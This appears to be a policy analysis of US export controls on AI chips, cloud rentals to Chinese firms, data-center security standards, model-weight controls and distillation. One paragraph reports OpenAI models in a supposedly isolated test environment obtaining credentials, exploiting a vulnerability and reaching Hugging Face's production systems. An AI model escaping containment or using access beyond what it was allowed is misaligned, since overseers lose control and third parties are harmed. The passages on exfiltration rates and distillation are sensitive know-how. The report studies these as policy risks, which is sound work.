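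A week before the rule came out, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. If the quota counts chips, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, about six times what § 744.24 allows without a license. A percentage limit keeps a provider from depending on Chinese customers, but it lets larger providers supply more computing power to China.

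### A provider with two linked sites

Suppose a Dutch cloud company has 1,000 H100s in Rotterdam and 400 B200s in Lyon. Its software moves work between the two sites and keeps copies of customers' data at both, so the sites count as linked. The company has four tenants.

| Tenant | Home of ultimate parent | Site | Chips rented | TPP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean video company | Beijing | Rotterdam | 300 H100s | 4.75 |
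| German robotics firm | Hangzhou | Lyon | 120 B200s | 4.32 |
| Game developer registered in the Cayman Islands | Shenzhen | Rotterdam | 250 H100s | 3.96 |
| French drug company | Paris | Both | 450 H100s and 280 B200s | 17.20 |

The first three tenants all have Chinese parent companies, although none has a Chinese address on its contract. Together they rent 13.02 million, which is over the threshold. The French company's share is the largest but does not count. If the sites were not linked, the provider would not exceed the threshold at either, with 8.70 million in Rotterdam and 4.32 million in Lyon.

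Now suppose that the game developer signed last, in December 2026. Before then, the Chinese-owned tenants rented only 9.07 million and the provider needed no license. The new contract takes the total over 12 million and counts as a change of use, so the provider needs a license before it starts the service, even though every chip has been in place for a year. If all three had been tenants before November 19, the provider could have kept serving them until February 17 while it applied for a license.

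If the French company wants 50 more H100s, the seller needs a license to deliver them, because the requirement depends on the data center where the chips will run, not on which tenant will use them. A provider that discloses its tenants may therefore find it harder to buy chips for any of them.

The provider can apply for a license, reduce the Chinese-owned tenants' share by 65 H100s, which brings the total just below 12 million, or separate the sites so that they no longer share work or data. Morrison Foerster advises providers with several sites to consider a version of the third option, running the computing for Chinese-owned customers separately from the rest.

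A weakness in the rule is that a Chinese company could lawfully rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without crossing the threshold at any of them. This would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and a slow connection delays them all. It would work well for running a finished model for customers or for many small experiments. BIS says it wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to limiting training.

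A tenant's ownership can also change without any action by the provider. If a Shanghai group bought the French drug company, the count would rise from 13 million to 30 million on the day of the sale. A provider should therefore require tenants by contract to report a change of parent, and should check the larger tenants itself.

### A control on chips, not on computing services

BIS chose a narrower course than withdrawing its advisory opinions and declaring that computing services are exports. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule does not "entirely upend" the earlier position but materially narrows the exemption. The license requirement still applies only to moving a chip or changing who uses it or what it is used for.

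Because the cloud service itself is not treated as an export, providers can continue most of their business without a license, including renting ordinary processors, storage and small numbers of AI chips to Chinese companies. If the service were an export, a provider might have to classify what each foreign customer was using and check the destination every time someone logged in from a new country. A company with millions of accounts could not do that by hand. Under § 744.24, it can concentrate on its few large customers, who usually negotiate their contracts and have to identify themselves.

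The narrower approach also leaves a gap inside the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia is not exported or reexported, and the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. BIS describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to remain outside § 744.24, however many it rents. American officials can at least inspect a site in Virginia and order it to close an account, which they cannot do in Johor. But the location of the chips makes little difference to the risk that a Chinese developer will train a powerful model and download it.

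Chip controls are also harder to apply to services that were already running, because when a data center keeps an existing tenant, no chip moves and neither the user nor the use changes. BIS tells such data centers to get a license within 90 days "or face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips. This threat is strong against a cloud company that plans to grow, since it will need Nvidia's next generation, but weak against one that already has all the chips it wants.

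Foreign operators may hear about these duties mainly from their own governments. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that Malaysia was preparing an advisory for data center operators after the United States took action against entities there.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November 2026 thought they were acting lawfully, and the advisory opinions gave them good reason to think so. The new rule has made some of them less sure. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS included "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave such customers remote access.

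The argument may depend on the difference between "for" and "to". BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension" of existing controls, and says a license is already required to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in the listed countries. Greenberg Traurig describes the same requirement as covering exports "to" those entities. A data center in Norway that buys chips and rents them to ByteDance has not sent anything to ByteDance, but someone could argue that it acquired the chips for ByteDance, especially if it ordered them only after signing the contract. On that reading, some earlier shipments needed a license that nobody applied for.

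In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS told "bona fide operators of data centers" that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their advanced chips. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, by Propst, Capobianco and Gelula, takes this to mean that ordinary operation would not breach General Prohibition Ten, the rule against dealing in an item while knowing that its export broke the law. The assurance covers only operators acting in good faith, and BIS can withdraw it.

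The providers have the stronger case where they bought chips for their own business and rented them out at their own risk. BIS had twice advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it would be unfair to punish companies for believing it. Their case is weaker if the provider was only a front for its customer. Tan's article cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data center in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company. If Alibaba paid for the chips and controlled them, the deal looks like a disguised purchase, which has needed a license since 2023.

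Megaspeed, a Singapore company, faces two separate accusations. It built data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, which the advisory opinions seemed to permit. US officials also suspect it of sending chips into China, which would be illegal under any reading of the rules, but evidence of smuggling would not prove that the rentals were unlawful. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent elsewhere, the Associated Press reported, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

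### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question for future cases by changing the statute. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to remote access. Lawler told the House that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud".

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on Introl's company blog about data center equipment. The bill is not law. The Associated Press's November 16 report on the new rule mentions only passage by the House, and the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Lawler or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

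The November rule does much of what the bill's supporters wanted, but the bill would also give BIS power over the cloud service. BIS could then regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia, and could act against an existing cloud customer without first finding a transfer. A statute is also harder to undo than an interim rule, which a later administration, or this one after a trade deal, could rewrite in a few months.

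A general power over remote access could cover far more than AI chips, including the American design software and databases that engineers all over the world use through a browser. Whether the law harmed these engineers would depend on the rules BIS wrote under it. A threshold like the one in § 744.24 would spare nearly all of them, and Congress would be wise to put one in the bill.

### Customer identification by US cloud providers

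A limit on Chinese customers works only if providers know who their customers are. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their customers. The proposal grew out of a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented US servers under false names, and AI became a concern later.

Under the proposal, a US provider of rented servers, storage or networks would have to run a customer identification program, much as a bank does. It would collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify their identity. It would also have to identify the people who own or control a corporate customer. Foreign resellers of the provider's services would have to do the same, and the provider would be responsible for their compliance. Providers would also have to report to the Commerce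 Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

Unlike the chip rules, the proposal relies on the president's emergency economic powers. These cover transactions with foreigners in general, so it does not matter whether computing power is an export. The AI reporting duty was based partly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. He did not revoke the 2021 order, on which the identification duty is based, at that time.

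The proposal and § 744.24 would cover different companies. Under the proposal, Oracle would have to identify Tencent, and so would a data center in Virginia that § 744.24 seems to miss. Nscale and Megaspeed are foreign companies, so the proposal would affect them only if they resold an American provider's services. Identification would give the provider a customer's name and owner, which the provider could use to work out whether it was over the threshold, but it would not limit what anyone could rent.

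The proposal is broader than AI security requires. It would apply to a student in Nairobi who rents one small server as well as to a company that rents a thousand H100s. Because small accounts far outnumber large ones, checking them would cost the most, yet it would reveal the least about who is training large models. The wider coverage is easier to defend as a measure against hacking, where a single cheap server may be enough. A version for AI could start at a fraction of the § 744.24 threshold, perhaps a tenth, or about 76 H100s. That would be low enough to catch a buyer who splits an order among several accounts, and most cloud customers would still not have to fill in the form.

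## Security standards for overseas data centers

Even if a data center identifies every customer, chips can be stolen from its loading dock or a model can be stolen through a technician's laptop. Conditions on how the site protects its equipment address these risks. BIS created an approval program for foreign data centers in October 2024 and wrote a detailed security standard for it in January 2025, but never enforced the standard. The largest approvals since then, for buyers in the Persian Gulf, rest on terms the government negotiated privately.

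### The approval program of October 2024

Data centers approved under the Data Center Validated End User program can receive AI chips, and nearly everything else they need from the control list, without individual licenses. The program covers countries where AI chips require a license, except those under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about ten applications, few enough for officials to study each closely.

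An applicant gives BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and describes any dealings with organizations on the main US export and sanctions lists. It explains how it monitors each site and which employees can reach the machines or log in to them. It also submits plans for cybersecurity, for responding to incidents and for keeping prohibited vendors out of its supply chain. Finally, it estimates how much computing power each intended use requires. This is perhaps the most revealing item, because it can show that a company is requesting far more chips than it needs, such as 20,000 for work that requires 2,000.

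The company's own government must also assure the United States that the technology will be used safely and securely. A well-run data center could therefore fail to meet the requirements because its government did not want to give that assurance.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides whether to approve a data center. If it does, BIS sends a letter with conditions suited to the site. In examples BIS gave, the data center might agree to bar anyone working for a company on the Entity List, limit the computing power it supplies to countries of concern, and let US officials inspect. Twice a year, the data center reports its chip inventory, who received the chips and when, what the chips are used for, and which customers are using them.

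Everything in the application counts as a continuing statement of fact, so the data center must promptly report any material change. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval. After a revocation, the company must go back to applying for individual licenses.

A company can also lose its approval because US policy changes. An older version of the program has covered companies in China and India since 2007. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove Intel's former plant in Dalian and the Chinese operations of the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix. The Commerce Department described this as closing a loophole. A data center operator that relies on its approval to borrow money should allow for the possibility of losing it.

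### The standard of January 2025

The 2024 program required applicants to describe their security but set no minimum standard. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule also divided approvals into two types. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one "universal" approval to build data centers almost anywhere, within limits on how much computing power they placed abroad. Companies from other countries could get "national" approvals for specified locations. Arms-embargoed countries were excluded from both.

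The Bureau of Industry and Security made some of its building requirements very specific. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also needed a way to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

For cybersecurity, BIS used FedRAMP High, the set of controls that the US government requires of cloud companies holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Every year, an outside assessor that had already certified a cloud company at that level had to confirm compliance. Using an existing standard meant that BIS didn't have to write its own. Large American cloud companies already knew FedRAMP High well, but a new operator in Kenya or Kazakhstan would have had much more to learn.

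The operator also had to store advanced model weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave those machines over any connection. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the whole model out within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface for purposes such as answering requests.

Under that test, nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow interface. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a rate of only 63 kilobytes per second is enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in that time. A chatbot that sends each user 400 characters a second would reach that rate with about 160 simultaneous users.

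Staff could not enter the data center unescorted if they had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, or for a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. This would have excluded many experienced engineers in countries where Huawei built much of the telephone network. People who had worked for Chinese companies not on the list could qualify after extra checks. BIS also wanted the operator's owners to be free of Chinese control or influence, using a test adapted from the one for American defense contractors.

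The operator was also responsible for chips in transit. It had to use vetted shippers, record who held the chips at each stage, inspect them on arrival and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. It needed a disposal method for worn-out chips that someone else could verify. Every February and August it had to account for the chips at each facility, including those it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

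A company that broke these terms could lose its approval in one country or everywhere. The risk of losing it everywhere gave large cloud companies a strong reason to follow the terms even at their smallest foreign sites.

### What each measure would stop

| Measure | Threat it answers | Threat it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, alarms and windowless server rooms | Burglars who want the chips | A host government that orders the guards to stand aside |
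| Tracked shipments and inspection on arrival | Theft or tampering on the way | Removal of chips months after delivery |
| Chip accounting every six months | An operator that quietly sells some of its chips | Chips that stay in place and serve an undisclosed customer |
| FedRAMP High controls and a yearly assessment | Hackers who copy weights over the network | An administrator who misuses a valid login |
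| Limits on outgoing data | Bulk copying of weights through a service | A storage drive in someone's pocket |
| Staff vetting | Recruits with ties to a hostile government | Employees whom someone bribes or threatens later |
| Ownership review | Chinese investors with a say in management | Influence from a government that is not under an arms embargo |
| Customer lists and usage reports | Tenants that the operator hides from BIS | A front company that has fooled the operator |

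Chips are easier to protect than model weights because an inventory can show that a server is missing but not that someone has copied a model. Locks and inventories therefore mainly protect the hardware, while protecting the weights depends on software controls and the people who run them.

Counting chips also has a weakness, because stolen chips can be reported as failed. If a site with 10,000 chips reports that 300 have failed, BIS cannot tell whether those chips were scrapped or smuggled to Shenzhen. The disposal requirement would have helped if someone had compared the serial numbers of the failed chips with the inventory. Even so, a theft just after the August count could have gone unnoticed until the next count in February.

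### One building, three companies

BIS wrote many of these security standards as if one company ran the whole site, but often several do. Suppose a Brazilian property company owns a building in São Paulo and provides its power, cooling and guards, while a Canadian company owns the 4,000 H100s inside. An Indian company runs the software, signing up customers, assigning chips to them and keeping the usage logs.

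Under the 2024 program, an approved company may use its chips only at its "own facility". The older program for China and India also accepted a site over which the company had "effective control", but BIS left that phrase out of the data center program. On a strict reading, the Canadian company could not qualify in a rented building, however good the security was.

The later rules do not settle who is responsible either. When a data center's use changes so that it needs a license under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". In São Paulo that could be any of the three, so each company could honestly believe that the duty belonged to one of the others. BIS's May 2026 assurance that "bona fide operators" could keep using their chips is similarly unclear because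 BIS did not define the term, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

A sensible approach is to give each duty to the party that can see a problem and act on it. The property company controls access to the building, so it should guard the site, log visitors and stop equipment from leaving without the chip owner's consent. It does not need to know who the customers are, but the Indian company does, and only the Indian company can cut a customer off. The Indian company should therefore identify customers, keep the logs, protect stored weights and work out whether Chinese-owned tenants are near the 12 million TPP threshold. The tenants should name their ultimate parents, report any change and agree not to sublet without permission.

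That leaves the Canadian company with the inventory, the shipments and the disposal of old chips. It should also answer to BIS for the whole site, because it is the one that will want more chips and so has the most to lose. This would be unfair if it could not see what the others were doing, so its contracts should let it inspect the building, keep its own copy of the usage logs and replace the software company. The copy of the logs matters most, because without it the only record of who had used the chips might disappear if the Indian company went bankrupt or had something to hide.

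Some chip owners are shell companies with a bank loan, a lawyer's address, and no staff who could read a usage log. For their sites, BIS should make the software company the license holder, or at least a joint one.

Vetting staff is the duty that the companies are most likely to miss. Each would check its own employees, but nobody might check outside workers such as cooling contractors. One company should keep a single list of everyone who may enter the server rooms alone, whoever employs them. The property company is the natural choice, since its guards will have to use the list.

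BIS's May 2025 guidance already advises chip sellers to get written confirmation from the data center that the end user may operate there, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. That confirmation would not cover a software company that the buyer hired after delivery.

### What remains after the rescission

No data center ever had to meet the security standard in the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, and with its requirements on buildings, cybersecurity and staff in January 2026. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind and replace the rule. As a result, there is no record of what the standard would have cost or how many sites could have passed.

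The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about a rule that the government had disowned but not repealed. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule.

In its published agenda, BIS promised "a more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI abroad. It sent the White House a final replacement rule in February 2026. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

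The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists two parts that BIS kept, neither of which concerns data center security: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made AI chips.

The 2024 approval program is probably still in effect in its original form. BIS created it in a separate rule three months before the Diffusion Rule, so repealing the later additions would not by itself end it. If so, the security standard and the universal and national approvals are gone, while the application, semiannual reports and inspections remain. But the November rule also amended the part of the EAR that contains the program, and its summary does not mention the program. A company should confirm the current wording of § 748.15 with BIS before planning a data center that relies on the program.

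If the program survived, the November rule has made it more useful, because a Malaysian operator that now needs a license for every purchase has good reason to seek a single approval instead.

### The Gulf approvals

The largest recent approvals for foreign buyers went to companies in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the campus, and American companies would run the data centers. The two governments said they would reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The Emirates also promised to bring their security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

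In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The announcement did not specify those requirements. It named no security standard, assessor or inspection schedule, and it did not state what the companies would report, how often, or what they would lose by breaking the terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements are stricter than the 2025 standard or much weaker.

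The missing details matter more here than they would for an ordinary buyer because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the chairman of G42 is the Emirates' national security adviser. Guards and fences offer little protection against a host government with such influence over the company employing the guards. Having American companies run the data centers, as in the Abu Dhabi plan, protects better against that threat because the operator could refuse an improper order or at least report it. A determined government could still seize the chips, but it would then struggle to get replacements or spare parts from the United States.

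### Negotiated terms or a published standard

Private negotiation has advantages. Officials can address the particular danger at each site, which might be the state in Abu Dhabi or the cooling contractor in São Paulo. They can also keep the details of alarms and patrols from potential intruders. A published standard can also go out of date. The 2025 version cited a specific edition of the US government's cybersecurity goals, so BIS would have had to amend the rule to adopt a newer edition.

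A standard also costs small companies more per chip. A site with 500 chips needs night guards just as a site with 50,000 does, and its yearly assessment would cost more than a hundredth as much.

The case for publishing the terms is still stronger. If they are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials accepted weaker security in return for investment or a diplomatic favor. Other buyers cannot tell what would satisfy BIS, so they either wait or hire someone with contacts in Washington. BIS also has to enforce different promises at every site. With a common standard, an assessor who has learned to check one data center can check the next.

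Most of the 2025 standard, such as the requirement that server rooms have no windows, would be of little help to a thief. BIS could publish a minimum standard, with lighter requirements for small sites, and negotiate private additions where the location or owner warrants them. For each large approval, it could also name the standard, the assessor and the penalty for a breach, while keeping the guards' routes secret.

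The 2024 program was already close to this but lacked the minimum. BIS published what applicants had to disclose, provided a public list for the names and locations of approved companies, and put each company's conditions in a private letter.

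## Model weights as a controlled item

In January 2025 BIS made advanced model weights a controlled item, with their own classification number, 4E091. It also told foreign data centers how to store them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, model weights had never faced export restrictions before. BIS did not enforce the control and removed it in November 2026, but the case for it is worth examining because a later government could bring it back.

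### A definite file that anyone can copy

Weights fit export law better than most of what a model developer sells. A chat service has no obvious moment of export, but weights are a file, and a developer knows when it sends the file and who receives it. BIS has long counted sending code out of the country, or offering it for download abroad, as an export, as Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

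Model weights are hard to control because the file is easy to move. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes and takes about 37 minutes to send over a fast office connection (10 gigabits per second). The sender still has the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

A single failure may be enough to defeat an export control on model weights, because the recipient can make as many copies as it likes. A chip control that fails one time in a hundred still keeps most of the chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the risk of copying as a reason for examining every application to export weights.

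### The control of January 2025

Classification 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need nearly ten months to reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, about 4 percent of the chip-hours those 10,000 H100s would need.

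BIS used the number of computing operations in training as a stand-in for a model's ability, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted toward the total, but collecting data did not. BIS did not control the weights of smaller models because they were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

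Open weights were exempt whatever their size. At the time, BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A company could also train an open model further and keep the result private without bringing it under the control. The limit on this added training was 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

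A closed model was also exempt if it was weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal it. This exemption would have grown as open models improved. Had the control been in force when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the release would have exempted every closed American model that scored below it. BIS planned to compare models on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", so a closed model with average general scores and exceptional hacking ability could have been exempt.

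BIS reviewed license applications for the weights of models still under control with a presumption of denial, unless the weights were going to one of 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan or Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or those countries could also use a license exception to receive weights almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Eligibility depended on where the company was headquartered, so a Brazilian company could not have used the exception even for a site in Paris. Sites outside the allied countries had to meet the cybersecurity, weight-storage and staff-vetting parts of the data center standard.

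The license requirement did not apply to foreign employees of American and allied companies. A Chinese researcher at a laboratory in San Francisco, for example, could work with the weights without a license. Laboratories that recruit internationally would have struggled without this exemption, but under it they had to rely on their own vetting to guard against dishonest employees.

BIS extended the control to weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to the EAR, treating the weights as a product of the data center. If a French company trained a large closed model on H100s in Lyon, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, even if it had trained them further on other chips. BIS could have enforced this against a company that wanted more American chips, but a laboratory in Hangzhou that already had its chips and model would have had little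 reason to apply for a license.

BIS also warned American cloud providers to ask whether such customers as the US subsidiaries of foreign companies planned to export the weights of models they trained. If an Emirati company's US subsidiary trained a model above the threshold in Virginia, the training itself exported nothing, but the parent might later ask for the weights. If the provider did not ask about the customer's plans, and the customer exported the weights without a license, BIS could accuse the provider of aiding the violation.

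BIS put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or programming interface. It wanted foreign customers to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in a secure location.

### What remains after the removal

In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule as formalizing its May 2025 announcement, and gave no separate reason for dropping the control on model weights.

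Private weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, like nearly everything else there. They most likely fall into EAR99, the category for items that BIS does not list individually. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a license, but they need one for embargoed countries such as Iran, companies on the Entity List, and weapons programs and military intelligence services. BIS can also write to a particular developer and require a license, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

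On this reading, an American developer that has received no such letter could sell a copy of its best model to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a license, although it could not sell that company a single H100. A leading developer is unlikely to do this, since it would be handing over its main asset. A struggling company would be more likely to sell its models to pay its debts.

BIS now controls weights mainly through the chips that produce them. Chinese buyers of licensed chips must not pass trained weights to users they have not disclosed, and § 744.24 limits how much computing power a Chinese company can rent abroad. That section exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them less of a threat.

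### Does the case for control hold up?

The case for controlling weights depends on three claims: that anyone who has the weights has the model's abilities, that developers can keep the weights from leaking, and that rivals have no model as good.

A model's abilities lie mostly in its weights. BIS pointed out that a model without trained weights produces meaningless output, while the rest of the design is often public or fairly easy to work out. Someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards against dangerous requests more easily than someone who only uses the model online.

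A thief would still need chips to run the model, but not many. Three standard servers with 24 H200s between them have enough memory for a 2.8-terabyte model. Their combined TPP is about 380,000, or 3 percent of the amount a data center can supply to Chinese companies without a license. Chip limits therefore do much more to stop a rival from training a model than from running a stolen one.

Stolen weights lose value with time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on a simulated attack on a company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A file stolen in 2024 would have had little value by 2026, so a control that only delays a leak by a year or two still has some value.

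Whether developers can keep their weights safe depends on who is trying to steal them. Export licensing does little to stop theft directly, because thieves do not apply for licenses and are already breaking other laws. It can help indirectly, because BIS can set conditions on how license holders store the weights.

A developer also cannot always tell how well it has isolated its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running in a test environment that the company thought was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's weak containment and its decision to reduce the models' safeguards, and they object to describing the models as having gone rogue. Nobody stole weights, but a company that wrongly believes its models are contained could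 make the same mistake about its defenses against intruders.

The claim that rivals have nothing as good is the hardest to maintain, because developers keep publishing capable models. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced it. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results below, which show that Kimi K3, an open model, was useful to attackers but well behind the best closed models.

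| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws (out of 41) that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table suggests. The comparison is more relevant to theft, because someone who stole the models would run them without those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

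On this evidence, the best closed weights were still well worth stealing in mid-2026. But the open model had carried out one complete network attack, and nobody can withdraw its weights now that they are public. The case for control is therefore strong only for the few models that are clearly ahead of anything public, and only until public models catch up.

A fixed threshold is a poor way to pick out those models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If the number of training operations grows at a similar rate, a threshold set at the frontier will, after two years, be between a quarter and a twelfth of the computing used at the new frontier. The 2025 exemption for models weaker than the best open one would have corrected for much of this if someone had kept the comparison up to date.

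BIS would probably have refused a license to send a model to one company in Brazil, but the developer could have published the same file for everybody because open weights were exempt. The exemption exists partly for legal reasons, since published information mostly falls outside the EAR, and the 1990s disputes over encryption code showed that restricting publication raises free speech questions. An American ban on publication also would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which now lead in open models. A ban would make sense only if an American company were about to publish a model far better than any existing open one, and BIS said in 2025 that it would keep watching for that.

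### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The resulting model has different weights, so the developer has not copied the controlled file.

The answers used to distill a model take up little space. Ten million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 60 gigabytes. At 63 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take six months to leak, but the answers would take 11 days, and they could pass through the kind of narrow interface that the January 2025 standard allowed. The standard did require data centers to secure the interface against "model extraction attacks", a phrase broad enough to include distillation, but limiting the flow of data is not enough to prevent it. The provider also has to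 notice when a customer's questions look like a training set.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

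Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and no law forbids the technique as such. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and a company that opens accounts under false names to get around those terms goes beyond normal practice.

It is less clear how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kimi K3 failed to exploit any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, which suggests that distillation has limits. American services try to refuse requests for working attacks, so a distiller could collect few such answers.

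Export law hardly applies to any of this, because BIS has not traditionally treated the use of hosted software as an export. BIS could add the six companies to the Entity List. That would punish them for distilling but would not close their accounts, and they could keep buying access through resellers. The Remote Access Security Act might give BIS authority over the service itself, but BIS would still have to distinguish distillers from other heavy users.

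The developer is better placed to stop customers from training other models on its model's outputs. It can look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions, limit how much a new customer can use, and withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Identity checks on large customers would help more than putting weights back on the control list.

### What a security duty could require

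Locked server rooms and vetted technicians protect a copy of the weights at someone else's site. The developer also has its own copies, which its researchers use every day. The best-known scale for protecting these is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

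| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Leading developers have made narrower security promises than RAND's scale allows for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put its own "ASL-3" security standard into effect. The standard is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers but excludes the most sophisticated insiders, which puts it somewhere near RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale directly and recommends levels between 2 and 4 depending on what a model can do, but does not say Google has reached them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its own "High" standard. None of the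 three companies claims in these documents to have reached level 4 or 5, the levels that matter most if the worry is Chinese intelligence.

Demanding level 5 now would be unreasonable, because RAND's researchers thought in 2024 that no company could reach it without government help. Level 3 is a fair minimum for any closed model clearly ahead of the best open one, with level 4 to follow by a set date.

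A developer would keep a record of every complete copy of the weights, store them on machines with tightly limited outgoing connections, and require two people to approve any transfer. An outside assessor would test these arrangements, including against attacks by AI agents running inside the network. The developer would report a suspected theft within a day or two. The January 2025 standard allowed 30 days to report a chip lost in transit, which is far too long for weights that someone can copy in under an hour.

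Some of this would slow research, since staff who experiment on a model need access to its weights. That is a good reason to apply the duty to a handful of models and to drop it once an open model is as capable.

BIS could require developers to secure their model weights only as a condition of exporting, so the duty would not reach a developer that kept all its weights in the United States. Most of the copies worth stealing may well be there. Requiring developers to protect those copies would take an act of Congress, or a government contract that makes security a term of the purchase.

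## Access to a running model as an export

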